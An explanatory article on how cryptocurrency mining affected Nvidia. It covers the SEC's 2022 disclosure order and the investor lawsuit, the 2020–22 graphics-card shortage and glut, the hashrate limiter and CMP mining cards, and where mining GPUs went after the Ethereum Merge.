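Nvidia follows sales to the public closely, and Huang told investors in 2015 that the company checked them "literally every day". But Nvidia cannot tell from those figures how buyers use their cards, and one person may play games in the evening and mine overnight.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that Nvidia knew about large-scale mining on its gaming cards. A former Nvidia account manager in China said that mining companies ordered 50,000 or 100,000 gaming cards at a time from card makers. A former employee in Moscow estimated that miners were buying half of the Nvidia gaming cards sold in Russia by early 2018. Both accounts come from the investors' complaint, and Nvidia disputes how much they prove. The company's software licence is firmer evidence. From January 2018 it barred customers from using gaming cards in data centres, except for "blockchain processing",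 which includes mining.

Nvidia's main response was a chip made only for mining, launched in May 2017 to supply miners without taking cards from gamers. It reported sales of this chip outside its gaming business, so investors could see that part of its mining revenue but had to guess at the rest.

### The SEC's order

On 6 May 2022, the SEC found that Nvidia had given investors misleading reports for two quarters of its fiscal 2018, covering May to October 2017. Gaming revenue in those quarters had grown 52% and then 25% from a year earlier. Sales staff, particularly in China, had reported that miners were driving much of the increase. The SEC accepted that Nvidia could not track which cards went to miners, but the company's employees had made estimates indicating that mining was a significant factor in the growth.

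Nvidia's quarterly reports did not mention that mining was a factor in its gaming growth. They did mention mining as a significant source of revenue from its special mining chips, and the SEC concluded that this made the omission worse, because readers would assume that mining had largely not affected gaming revenue. Nvidia first disclosed the link in its annual report, on 28 February 2018.

Nvidia paid $5.5 million and agreed not to break the same rules again, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty equaled about five hours of its fiscal 2018 revenue. The SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to mislead, because the rules do not require intent. Its order does not estimate how much miners had spent.

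### The investors' lawsuit and its rival estimates

Investors had sued Nvidia and Huang in December 2018, a month after the share price fell. They alleged fraud, a much more serious charge than the SEC's, and needed a figure for mining sales to support it.

The investors suing Nvidia had two estimates of its revenue from mining. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank not involved in the case, estimated in January 2019 that Nvidia had made $1.95 billion from mining between February 2017 and July 2018. Nvidia had reported about $602 million. Prysm Group, an economics consultancy the investors hired, estimated $1.728 billion for the last 15 of those 18 months.

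Prysm measured how much the peak hashrate of each of the three most popular GPU-mined coins had grown from one quarter to the next. It calculated that supplying that growth would take at least 16.9 million GTX 1060s. It assumed that Nvidia had made 69% of them, and multiplied that number by the card's list price less 33% for the retailer's share.

The figures for each quarter, in millions of dollars, come from Fletcher and Sanchez. Some are differences between the totals that they give.

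| Period | Mining-chip sales Nvidia reported | Prysm's estimate of all mining sales | Implied sales of gaming cards to miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2017 | 150 | 349 | 199 |
| August–October 2017 | 70 | 299 | 229 |
| November 2017–January 2018 | 75 | 541 | 466 |
| February–July 2018 | 307 | 539 | 232 |
| Total | 602 | 1,728 | 1,126 |

If Prysm was right, about two-thirds of Nvidia's mining revenue was reported as gaming revenue. Prysm's estimate and Nvidia's account differed most around the new year, when the price of ether peaked. In February 2018, Huang called cryptocurrency a small part of the business in that quarter, while Prysm's estimate put it at nearly 20% of the company's revenue.

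Nvidia criticized Prysm's method, which assumed that all new hashrate came from newly bought GPUs. Some of it came from gamers mining on cards they already had, and by mid-2018 some may have come from ASICs. The 69% market share is also doubtful, because Prysm took it from Jon Peddie Research's figures for the second half of 2016, before the boom, and that firm thought AMD had gained most from miners in 2017. Prysm also assumed that no miner had retired a card, which may have caused an error in the other direction.

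Nvidia very probably sold miners far more than the $602 million of chips it reported, even if the estimate of its share is well off. If the share had been 50%, Prysm's total would drop to about $1.25 billion, still twice what Nvidia reported. The share would have to be as low as 24% for the two figures to match. Prysm's exact figure of $1.728 billion does not deserve much trust, though.

The majority of the judges were impressed by how closely the two estimates agreed. They scaled RBC's figure for unreported sales from 18 months to 15 and got $1.125 billion, compared with Prysm's $1.126 billion. The match is partly luck, because the scaling assumes that mining sales were the same in every quarter. Sales were probably well below average in the three months they should have removed, February to April 2017, which came before ether's main rise.

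### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia's main argument is that it told investors that miners were buying gaming cards and that it could not count how many. In August 2017 its executives said miners had "probably also increased the demand" for these cards. In November they said gaming cards had met a portion of mining demand, but that the amount was difficult to quantify. By May 2018, Huang was saying miners had bought a lot of gaming cards and driven up prices.

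But on the same August 2017 call, Huang said that the special chip served the vast majority of mining demand. Prysm estimated its share at 43% that quarter. Investors who heard both remarks would have known that miners bought some gaming cards but would have badly underestimated how many.

Nvidia also argued that the investors could not point to any internal document that Huang had read and that contradicted him. Instead, it said, they had hired an expert to produce a number years later and then accused Huang of hiding it. Judge Gabriel Sanchez agreed, writing in his dissent that it was more plausible that the executives launched the mining chip and adjusted supply to cope with demand than to hide a crash they knew was coming.

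Huang's surprise in November 2018 can support either side. It suggests that Nvidia misjudged the market, because a chief executive who knew that miners were buying so many cards would have been foolish to send more to shops as ether fell. But the SEC's findings show that people lower down in the company had a better idea of how much miners were buying.

### Where the case stands

A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2021. In August 2023 the appeals court voted two to one to revive it against Nvidia and Huang, but not against two other executives. At that stage the judges had to treat the investors' plausible allegations as true, so they did not decide whether Huang had misled anyone. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal, then dismissed the appeal in December 2024 without deciding the dispute.

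On 25 March 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam allowed the investors to sue as a group, according to Bloomberg Law's *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit* (2026). Nvidia asked to appeal, arguing in part that group status pressures companies to settle regardless of a case's merits (domain-b, 2026).

The two sides agreed to settle for $290 million in September 2026, and the investors asked the court to approve the settlement on 24 November (Richards, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to pay $290M to resolve claims it misled investors*). It would cover people who bought Nvidia shares between 10 August 2017 and 15 November 2018 and still held them on 16 November, the first trading day after the bad news. Lawyers could receive up to $62 million of it. Nvidia denies wrongdoing and expects its insurers to pay most of the settlement (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018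 Lawsuit*). The investors have asked Gilliam to consider preliminary approval at a hearing on 4 February 2027.

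## The 2020–2022 shortage and its end

For about eighteen months from the autumn of 2020, few people could buy a new graphics card at its list price. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 at $699 on 17 September 2020, and the rush of buyers took down its online store. Makers shipped about 49 million desktop cards in 2021, the most in four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*, but buyers wanted many more. During 2022 the shortage turned into a glut, and Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by more than half in six months.

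### Four pressures on the same cards

Gamers wanted more cards because they were stuck at home. PC sales in the last quarter of 2020 were 26% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia's RTX 30 and AMD's RX 6000 cards, both released that autumn, were also much faster than the models before them, so owners of older cards had a reason to upgrade.

Miners came back at almost the same time. Peddie's *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* puts the price of ether at $240 in mid-2020 and about $4,000 at its May 2021 peak. The price later passed $4,800.

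Makers could not raise production quickly because of a worldwide chip shortage. Samsung, which made the chips for Nvidia's new cards, was short of wafers. TSMC made AMD's chips and the processors for the new PlayStation and Xbox consoles. Memory and smaller parts were scarce too, and Peddie reported that the prices of some components had risen by as much as 70% since the start of 2021.

Resellers used bots, programs that watch shop websites and buy cards the moment they appear, and then listed the cards on eBay at around twice the retail price. According to Peddie, some resellers mined with the cards before selling them. The American retailer Best Buy responded by selling cards only in its stores, one to a customer.

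It is hard to say how much of the shortage each group caused, because the separate effects do not sum to the total. Suppose makers can deliver 12 million cards in a quarter, and gamers normally want 10 million at list price. If the pandemic and mining each add 3 million to demand, buyers are 4 million cards short. Removing either one would cut the shortage to 1 million, so each seems responsible for three-quarters of it. Resellers mostly pass cards on to gamers and miners, so they change who gets a card and at what price more than they change total demand.

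During the Litecoin rush of 2013, prices soared for AMD's cards but not for Nvidia's, which suggested that miners were driving the increase. In 2021 both makers' cards sold out, so comparing the two did not show whether miners were responsible.

Miners can have a large effect on prices even if they buy few of the cards. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* models a market in which miners are the marginal buyers, meaning the ones whose bids set the price. They bid until a card's cost equals the income they expect from it:

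price of card = ether paid per unit of hashrate × card's hashrate × price of ether × length of the investment

Under this formula, a card's price doubles when the price of ether doubles, and gamers have to match it. The formula leaves out electricity costs and the extra hashrate that a higher ether price attracts, so it probably overstates how closely card prices follow ether.

### Estimates of what miners bought

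Jon Peddie Research estimates mining demand from the ratio of graphics cards sold to PCs sold, and attributes any excess over the normal trend to mining. Dedicated miners build rigs without buying ordinary PCs, so a surge in mining raises the ratio. It was about 34% in 2014 and reached up to 70% during the boom of 2016–18. By early 2021 it had jumped from 25% to as much as 50%.

Using this method, Peddie estimated that miners and speculators bought about 25% of cards in the first quarter of 2021, or 700,000 cards worth some $500 million. The 25% must refer only to the midrange and high-end cards that the model covers, which numbered about 2.8 million. Makers shipped about 12 million desktop cards of all kinds per quarter that year, so 700,000 was about 6% of the total.

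The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. If the ratio is 50%, a normal level of 37.5% implies that a quarter of cards were surplus to PC buyers' needs, while a normal level of 25% implies that half were. Gamers putting new cards in old PCs also raised the ratio, and a great many were probably doing so after the autumn launches. The fall in PC sales in the first quarter of 2021 raised it too. But the method can underestimate mining because it misses gamers who mined in their spare time and miners who bought whole PCs. Peddie acknowledged that the model was less precise than in 2017 because so many parts were in short supply.

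Bitpro Consulting, which buys and refurbishes used mining hardware, estimated that Ethereum miners spent about $15 billion on GPUs over 18 months. Bloomberg published the figure in June 2022. According to Cibean's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards*, the figure excludes other mining rig parts and cards that gamers used for both gaming and mining. Bitpro's business gives it a good view of the market, but neither Cibean nor Tom's Hardware explains how the company reached its total.

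Tom's Hardware estimated that the $15 billion would buy 14.2 million cards at $1,056 each, the average price implied by Jon Peddie Research's valuation of 2021 desktop card sales at $51.8 billion. That would be 19% of the 73.55 million desktop cards that makers shipped from October 2020 to March 2022. Tom's Hardware then assumed that about as many GPUs shipped in laptops, which lowered miners' estimated share of all GPUs to roughly 10%.

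| | Jon Peddie Research | Bitpro | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January–March 2021 | 18 months to mid-2022 | October 2020–March 2022 |
| Buyers counted | Miners and speculators | Ethereum miners | Ethereum miners |
| Method | Cards sold beyond the usual ratio to PCs | Not explained | Bitpro's total divided by an average price |
| Result | 700,000 cards, $500 million | $15 billion | 14.2 million cards |
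| Share as published | 25% (of midrange and high-end cards) | None | 10% (of desktop and laptop GPUs) |
| Share of all desktop cards | About 6% | None | About 19% |
| Main omissions | Gamers who also mined; miners who bought PCs | Gamers who also mined | Mining-only cards; laptops used for mining |

The estimate depends heavily on the card price used. Cibean gives an average of almost $800 for 2021, also from Jon Peddie Research, which would raise the miners' purchases to nearly 19 million cards, or 25% of desktop shipments. But miners preferred powerful cards. High-end cards averaged $1,358 in the first quarter of 2021, and at that price $15 billion buys 11 million cards, or 15% of shipments. Some of the money also went on second-hand cards, which do not count as new shipments.

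Tom's Hardware's total averages 2.4 million cards per quarter, more than three times Peddie's figure for early 2021. The first quarter may have been below average, but ether was already rising quickly by then, so one of the estimates is probably far off. If Bitpro's total is right, a reasonable guess is roughly 15% to 25% of desktop cards, but that total is the least reliable part of the calculation.

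These figures don't support the headline of Wccftech's *Crypto Miners Not Gamers Were The Primary Buyers of GPU Since 2021*, which reported the same $15 billion. The desktop cards shipped in those six quarters were worth about $78 billion at $1,056 each.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia had suffered in 2018 because it could not tell gamers' demand from miners', and in February 2021 it tried to separate the two. It announced that the RTX 3060, a $329 card, would detect Ethereum mining and halve its own hashrate. A gamer would notice no difference, but a miner would earn half as much and so, by the formula above, should be willing to pay only half as much. Nvidia also offered miners their own card, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), which had no socket for a monitor.

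Soon after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that disabled the limiter. In May it announced versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 with the limiter, and the new models it launched in June had it from the start. Cards that Nvidia had already sold still mined at full speed. AMD set no limits because, as Peddie put it, it saw miners as customers too. Mining software developers found partial ways around the limiter during 2021, and by the spring of 2022 some programs could remove it from most cards.

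Nvidia's sales of mining processors suggest that few miners switched to them. Sales were $550 million in fiscal 2022 (February 2021 to January 2022), according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2023), which was about 4% of what Nvidia earned from gaming. They peaked at $266 million in May to July 2021, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, and fell to $105 million the next quarter, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2022). Ether was close to its highest price ever at the time, so miners had not lost interest in mining, but they seem to have preferred cards they could later sell to gamers.

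The limiter may have left some cards for gamers that miners would otherwise have bought, though nobody seems to have measured this. The shortage still lasted into 2022. Nvidia also remained unsure who its customers were, and in August 2022 it said it was "unable to accurately quantify" how much the decline in mining had reduced demand for its gaming products. Peddie had predicted in mid-2021 that the limiter and the mining processors would "inoculate Nvidia against the possibility of another 2018-style crash".

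### Prices fall in 2022

Card prices started falling around the beginning of 2022. In The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices*, Mark D'Aria, Bitpro's chief executive, said prices were dropping 3% to 4% every week, or 12% to 16% a month. At that rate, a card selling for twice its list price on 1 January would have fallen to list price between the end of April and early June, which agrees with Wccftech's June report that prices had returned to normal. D'Aria mainly sells used cards, though, so the rate is only a rough guide to the price of new ones.

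By then it made little sense for a miner to buy a new card. Ethereum miners took in $528 million in June 2022, down 45.5% from May, according to The Block's *Ethereum mining revenues fell by roughly 45% in June*. With Tom's Hardware's figure of 14.2 million cards, that comes to $37 per card, before electricity. The true average was lower, because some of the revenue went to older cards and ASICs. At $37 a month, a $1,056 card would take more than two years to pay for itself, and Ethereum's developers expected to end mining in August, though it continued until September. People who had bought late were already losing money. Bloomberg described a man who had spent $30,000 on mining hardware in mid-2021 and had earned about $5,000 from it.

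Nvidia's revenue from gaming kept rising for several months after prices turned. These figures are in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2021 | 3,061 | 2,366 | 64.8% |
| August–October 2021 | 3,221 | 2,936 | 65.2% |
| November 2021–January 2022 | 3,420 | 3,263 | 65.4% |
| February–April 2022 | 3,620 | 3,750 | 65.5% |
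| May–July 2022 | 2,042 | 3,806 | 43.5% |
| August–October 2022 | 1,574 | 3,833 | 53.6% |
| November 2022–January 2023 | 1,831 | 3,616 | 63.3% |

Nvidia's gross margin hardly changed while cards were selling for double their list price, which fits Peddie's argument that distributors, shops and speculators were keeping the extra money.

Nvidia had its best quarter for gaming from February to April 2022, although street prices were already dropping quickly. Its revenue reflects shipments to distributors and card makers (sell-in), who were probably still filling orders from the shortage. Sales to the public (sell-through) weakened first. On 8 August, Nvidia warned investors about the quarter that had just ended, and Jensen Huang said its forecasts of gaming sell-through had "declined significantly as the quarter progressed" (NVIDIA, 2022). Nvidia cut shipments and helped its partners lower prices.

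Gaming revenue then fell 44% in one quarter and 57% over two quarters. As in 2008, distributors and shops exaggerated the drop by running down their stock. Suppose shops sell 100 cards a week and like to keep ten weeks' sales in stock, which is 1,000 cards. If sales fall to 80 a week, they need only 800 in stock. Over a 13-week quarter they sell 1,040 cards but order just 840, compared with 1,300 before. So a 20% fall in sales to the public cuts the chip maker's orders by 35%. If shops had built up 1,500 cards by the time sales fell, they would order only 340, a cut of 74%.

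### The $2.17 billion charge

Nvidia charged $2.17 billion against its fiscal 2023 profit for products it did not expect to sell. Of this, $1.04 billion was for inventory it already held and $1.13 billion was for inventory it had committed to buy. Nvidia had booked capacity far ahead during the shortage, and in May 2022 it had $9.59 billion of outstanding purchase and supply commitments. By January 2023 it had reduced them to $4.92 billion.

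The largest part of the charge, $1.22 billion, came in the quarter to July 2022. This included penalties for cancelling orders or leaving booked factory capacity unused. Another $702 million came in the next quarter.

This $2.17 billion total is a poor measure of the surplus of graphics cards because it also covers data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia does not divide it between gaming and data-centre products. Nvidia attributed the second charge largely to weaker data-centre demand in China. The US government also announced new restrictions that quarter on exporting the A100 and H100 to China.

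The size of the charge also depends on a forecast, because Nvidia has to estimate future sales to work out how much is surplus. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, identified these provisions as the only critical audit matter in NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), a label for areas that required especially difficult judgement.

Nvidia's own inventory grew from $2.6 billion in January 2022 to $5.16 billion a year later. Nvidia said this stock was mainly for new product launches, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the glut was worsening. *Nvidia Q3 FY23 results* (Patrizio, 2022) reports that Nvidia was holding back supply from distributors so that they could clear older stock.

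### Gaming or mining?

Weaker demand from miners probably explains much of the early fall in card prices. Prices began to drop at the start of 2022, soon after ether did, and kept falling as miners' income shrank. Ether was about $960 by June, 80% below its peak.

Whether miners caused most of the fall in Nvidia's revenue is less clear. If Bitpro's figure is right, they had been spending $2.5 billion a quarter on cards from both makers. If Nvidia made four-fifths of those cards and received half of what miners paid, after shops and resellers took their share, it would have been earning about $1 billion a quarter from mining. Losing that income would account for about half of the $2.05 billion fall in its gaming revenue between the best quarter and the worst. The four-fifths and one-half shares are guesses, and miners were probably already buying fewer cards than average by the spring of 2022,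 which would make their part in the fall smaller.

Nvidia's gaming revenue includes laptop chips, which few miners bought, and Nvidia said that laptops were the main reason for the 23% fall in August to October 2022. Its revenue from professional graphics, mostly cards for designers and engineers, fell 69%, from $643 million to $200 million, in the same nine months that gaming revenue fell 54%, from $3,420 million to $1,574 million. Unless miners had also been buying many professional cards, distributors running down their stock could cause a fall this large without a drop in demand from miners.

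Many gamers had also bought new cards or PCs in 2020 and 2021 and did not need another. Others had reason to wait for Nvidia's next generation, which went on sale in October 2022. The first of those cards, the RTX 4090, quickly sold out in many places, so enthusiasts still had money to spend.

Nvidia itself blamed the economy and, later, Covid lockdowns in China. That explanation deserves some caution, since three months before the August warning Nvidia had paid the SEC's fine over how it reported mining in 2017. This time, however, it told investors in its published commentary that mining affected demand but that it could not measure by how much. In November it added that Ethereum's switch away from mining might have increased sales of used cards and reduced demand for its cheaper models.

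Weaker demand from ordinary buyers and the running down of stocks probably explain more of the revenue drop than miners do. But Nvidia would have had fewer orders and cards on its books if mining had not worsened the shortage.

### Compared with 2018

Ether's price peaked in January 2018, and Nvidia disclosed its unsold Pascal cards ten months later. Ether peaked again in November 2021, and Nvidia issued its August 2022 warning after a similar delay of nine months.

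The 2022 surplus cost Nvidia much more than the 2018 one. Its November 2018 charge of $57 million was less than 2% of that quarter's revenue, while its $1.22 billion inventory charge in the quarter to July 2022 was 18%. Distributors and shops owned most of the 2018 surplus, but in 2022 Nvidia also had too much of its own, both in stock and on order.

Nvidia's total revenue fell less sharply in 2022 than in 2018. It dropped 31% in a single quarter at the end of 2018 (CoinDesk, 2019), whereas in 2022 it fell 19% in the worst quarter and 28% over two. Nvidia had become less dependent on gamers. In fiscal 2023, data-centre revenue rose 41% to $15.0 billion while gaming revenue fell 27% to $9.07 billion, leaving total revenue almost unchanged from the year before at $26.97 billion.

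Data-centre sales levelled off during 2022. Sales from May to July included $287 million of orders that Nvidia had delivered early on easier payment terms, although supply problems pushed some other orders into the next quarter. Some of the year's growth came from cloud companies buying GPUs to support contracts to rent computing power back to Nvidia. By January 2023 Nvidia had committed $2.23 billion to such contracts.

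Nvidia's gaming business took about a year to recover. Its revenue rose 16% in the quarter to January 2023 as the new cards went on sale, and a year later it was another 56% higher. Gaming revenue grew 15% in fiscal 2024, which NVIDIA's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributed to growing demand and distributors returning to normal stock levels. It was still about a sixth below its fiscal 2022 peak.

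## Where mining hardware went after September 2022

Until the Merge, Ethereum paid its miners about 13,000 ether a day, according to *How The Merge impacted ETH supply*, a page on the project's website. Those payments stopped on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to proof-of-stake, in which people who have deposited ether as a guarantee confirm the transactions. They share about 1,700 ether a day and do not need a GPU.

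About 20 million GPUs had been mining ether, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) gives the same number and estimates that they used 23 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 131 watts each. Dividing Ethereum's hashrate by 20 million gives 44 million attempts a second per GPU. Both figures are reasonable for a mid-range card, but ASICs supplied some of the hashrate, so the number of GPUs was probably a little lower.

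### Other coins

The quickest option was to mine another coin, which only meant changing the software. In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023), Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how many miners did this. They searched the 100 most valuable proof-of-work coins for any whose hashrate jumped around the day of the Merge.

Each coin has its own puzzle, so the hashrates are not directly comparable. The researchers looked up how fast 12 popular graphics cards worked on each puzzle. In the time a typical card takes to make one attempt at Ethereum's puzzle, it can make 1.94 attempts at the puzzle of a coin called Ergo. The card with the highest ratio can make 2.45. Ergo's hashrate rose by 123 trillion attempts a second. Dividing by 2.45 gives 50 trillion, the least Ethereum hashrate that could account for the rise.

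The table gives the results in trillions of attempts a second. The first two columns count attempts at each coin's own puzzle, and the last converts the increase into Ethereum attempts.

| Coin | 7 September 2022 | 15 September 2022 | Minimum increase, as Ethereum hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 49.7 | 308.0 | 226.6 |
| Ergo | 26.1 | 149.4 | 50.3 |
| EthereumPoW | – | 46.2 | 46.2 |
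| Ravencoin | 3.8 | 18.8 | 21.7 |
| Ethereum Fair | – | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Other coins | | | 7.4 |
| Total | | | 358.1 |

EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair were copies of Ethereum that their backers launched to keep proof-of-work going. At least 41% of Ethereum's hashrate, which had been 873.9 trillion hashes per second on 7 September 2022, moved to other coins. Most of it soon left again. On 1 March 2023, when the study ended, the five main coins still had extra hashrate equal to at least 12% of Ethereum's 7 September level.

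The 41% may overstate how many GPUs moved. Some of the increase may have come from Ethereum ASICs, which could mine only Ethereum Classic and the two copies. Those three coins account for 78% of the increase. The method also measures hashrate growth without identifying the machines, so it would count new miners as former Ethereum miners.

*Ethereum Merge*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), estimates that Ethereum's electricity use fell by 99.99% on the day of the Merge, but this leaves out the 12% still mining other coins. If those miners used an average amount of electricity per attempt, they were still consuming 2.8 million megawatt-hours a year. The true figure is probably lower, because people with inefficient cards had the most reason to quit.

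The smaller coins could not support more miners because, like Ethereum, they pay out a limited number of coins a day. Five months after the Merge, the five coins had about a fifth of Ethereum's old hashrate, including the miners they had before the Merge, and income per attempt had settled at about one-eighth of what Ethereum used to pay. So together they paid out 2% to 3% of what Ethereum had.

In the first days, a few miners made large profits on the two copies by mining at very low difficulty, for 2 hours on one and 25 hours on the other. Ergo's puzzle instead became much harder because large miners rushed in. The software was slow to make it easier again, so mining Ergo was unprofitable for long periods until the developers changed the rules.

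### One card before and after

The CMP 170HX, the fastest card that Nvidia made for mining, makes 164 million attempts a second and draws 250 watts. On 7 September 2022 it supplied about 1 part in 5.3 million of Ethereum's hashrate, so its share of the 13,000 ether in daily mining rewards was 0.00244 ether. That was worth $3.90 before transaction fees, with ether trading at about $1,600. The card used 6 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which cost $0.50 at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI uses for US data centres.

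Kiffer and colleagues measured an 87.7% drop in income per attempt, so the same card would have earned about $0.48 a day by mining other coins five months later.

| Price of electricity | Power cost per day | Profit per day before the Merge | Profit per day five months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per kWh | $0.30 | $3.60 | $0.18 |
| 8.34 cents per kWh | $0.50 | $3.40 | –$0.02 |
| 20 cents per kWh | $1.20 | $2.70 | –$0.72 |

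Under the shutdown rule, only an owner with cheap electricity should have kept the card running. The card is unusually efficient, and most others did worse.

On miners' forums, Kiffer and colleagues found people who kept mining because they were betting that their coins would rise, believed in proof-of-work, or used the heat. A 250-watt card warms a room as much as a 250-watt electric heater, so in winter someone who would otherwise have run the heater could earn $0.48 a day in coins at no extra electricity cost. Betting on the coins is harder to justify, because at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour a miner was paying $1.20 a day in electricity for coins that an exchange would sell for $0.48.

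### Cards resold to gamers

If at least 12% of the hashrate stayed on other coins, up to 88% of the GPUs, or about 17 million, stopped mining and were either put to another use or left unused. Many people expected miners to flood the second-hand market. The average eBay prices below come from Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) and the site's other price reports. The RTX 3080 and 3070 came out in 2020, and the RX 5700 XT and RTX 2060 in 2019.

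| Period | RTX 3080 | RTX 3070 | RX 5700 XT | RTX 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $1,613 | $1,086 | $810 | $518 |
| August 2022 | $665 | $463 | $276 | $217 |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $609 | $430 | $218 | $225 |
| October 2022 | $562 | $376 | – | – |
| December 2022 | $616 | $397 | $168 | $184 |
| January 2023 | $588 | $397 | $165 | $183 |
| June 2023 | $432 | $286 | $132 | $148 |

Most of the fall in prices came before the Merge. The price of an RTX 3080 fell by $1,004 between January and early September 2022, about 12% a month, and by $177 over the next nine months, less than 4% a month. Miners started selling early because Ethereum's developers had announced the Merge long in advance and ether's price was falling. Used prices dropped 17% in June 2022 alone (Tom's Hardware). That month, eBay sellers offered RTX 3080s in lots of six for as little as $2,500, when each card was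 earning about $0.85 a day after electricity (Tom's Hardware).

The price of a used RTX 3080 even rose in December, partly because Nvidia's next generation was expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Retail Nvidia RTX 30-Series GPU Prices Are on the Rise* listed the new RTX 4080 at a retail price of $1,477, and several new RTX 30 cards had risen more than 10% in a month. Those prices made a used RTX 3080 at about $600 look reasonable.

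Miners' sales probably pushed down the prices of the cards they had liked best. AMD's RX 5700 XT is roughly a third faster than Nvidia's RTX 2060 in games without ray-traced lighting, and it was also very good at mining. It cost 56% more than the RTX 2060 in January 2022 but 3% less by the first half of September. Its price had dropped 21% from its August average, while the RTX 2060's had risen slightly. Walton, who compiled the figures, reported a further fall of 14% in October. Gamers' preference for Nvidia explains some of the gap, but that preference already existed in January.

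Buyers also seem to have become warier of used cards, or at least less willing to pay nearly full price for them. Most used cards were 10% to 15% cheaper than new ones in September 2022. By June 2023 a used RTX 3080 was 39% cheaper than a new one, which cost $712, though some of that gap may reflect shops asking unrealistic prices for their last few new cards. Tom's Hardware thought it very likely that nearly all the older models on eBay had been used for mining, apart from those with only 4 gigabytes of memory, which had become too little to mine Ethereum.

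eBay is a good place to see prices but a poor one to count cards. Its buyers took about 20,000 cards from the recent generations in December 2022, a busy month, and at that rate it would take about 70 years to sell 17 million. Most former mining cards must have gone through bulk dealers and local marketplaces, stayed with gamers who had only mined on the side, or ended up in storage. Nobody seems to have counted how many went where.

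A miner's returns depended heavily on when they bought the card. A miner who paid the $699 list price for an RTX 3080 in 2020 could sell it two years later for about $609, losing $90 on the card but keeping all the ether it had mined. A miner who bought one for $1,613 in January 2022 lost $1,004 on the resale. By early February, even the larger RTX 3090 was earning less than $4 a day. Eight months at $4 a day would have brought in $960, which is less than that resale loss.

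### Cards that could only mine

Gamers could not use Nvidia's CMP mining cards because the cards had no socket for a monitor. Wuebbling (2021), in the Nvidia post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, presented this as a benefit to miners, saying it improved airflow and let them pack the cards more densely. Wuebbling also argued that the cards would not reduce the supply to gamers because they used chips that did not qualify for gaming cards.

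The cards brought in $155 million in their first quarter, February to April 2021 (GfxSpeak, *Nvidia’s Q1 FY22 results*). Nvidia told investors to expect $400 million in the next quarter (NVIDIA, *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*), but sold $266 million. By the quarter ending in January 2022, sales had fallen to $24 million (NVIDIA, *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*).

*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) divides revenue by street prices to estimate that Nvidia sold between 460,000 and 640,000 of these cards that year. Nvidia receives less than the street price, so the real number is probably higher. If it received half the street price, it sold about a million.

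The CMP 170HX, which cost $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021, looks like the best candidate for reuse. It has the same chip as the A100, but with 70 processing blocks enabled instead of 108. Its memory is nearly as fast, at 1,493 billion bytes a second compared with 1,555 billion. However, it has only 8 gigabytes of memory, while an A100 has 40 or 80, and its connection to the rest of the computer is very slow.

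Nvidia also slowed down arithmetic on the CMP 170HX. AI models mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which modern GPUs do in a single instruction called a fused multiply-add. On this card, ordinary 32-bit calculations that use the instruction run at 0.39 trillion operations a second, about one thirty-second of the 12.6 trillion the chip should reach. Mining barely uses such arithmetic, so miners would not have noticed.

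Xing tested a hobbyist workaround that recompiles software to multiply and add in separate steps, which Nvidia had not slowed. Speed rose to about 6.2 trillion operations a second. That is half the chip's potential and about the most the workaround can give, since each pair of operations now takes two instructions instead of one. The card's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need, stayed slow. Its 16-bit arithmetic reached about 50 trillion operations a second in simple tests but only about 6.3 trillion in PyTorch, the most widely used AI software.

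Xing then ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, chosen because it fits in the card's 8 gigabytes of memory. With the workaround, the card processed prompts at 14% to 45% of the speed its specifications suggest. It generated answers at up to 78%, because generation depends more on memory speed, which Nvidia had not restricted. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so storing it would take at least 18 of these cards.

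Nvidia's post does not mention the slower arithmetic. Nvidia most likely limited it because an unrestricted card at $4,500 would have competed with the much more expensive A100. The limits also kept miners from later selling the cards to AI researchers, much as the missing monitor socket kept them from selling to gamers. Xing thinks the CMP 170HX could still be useful for small models in places such as China, where US export controls make better GPUs hard to get, but its owner needs to know how to program GPUs.

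### From mining to AI

Some mining companies tried to rent out their GPUs. Hut 8 and HIVE, two large listed miners, announced after the Merge that they would use their GPUs for AI and other heavy computing and expand their Bitcoin mining. Both were reporting large losses at the time, according to Kiffer and colleagues.

An ordinary mining rig makes a poor AI server because it typically holds six or eight gaming cards, each with 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, connected by thin cables that carry little data. When Hut 8 opened its AI rental business in September 2024, it used 1,000 new H100s.

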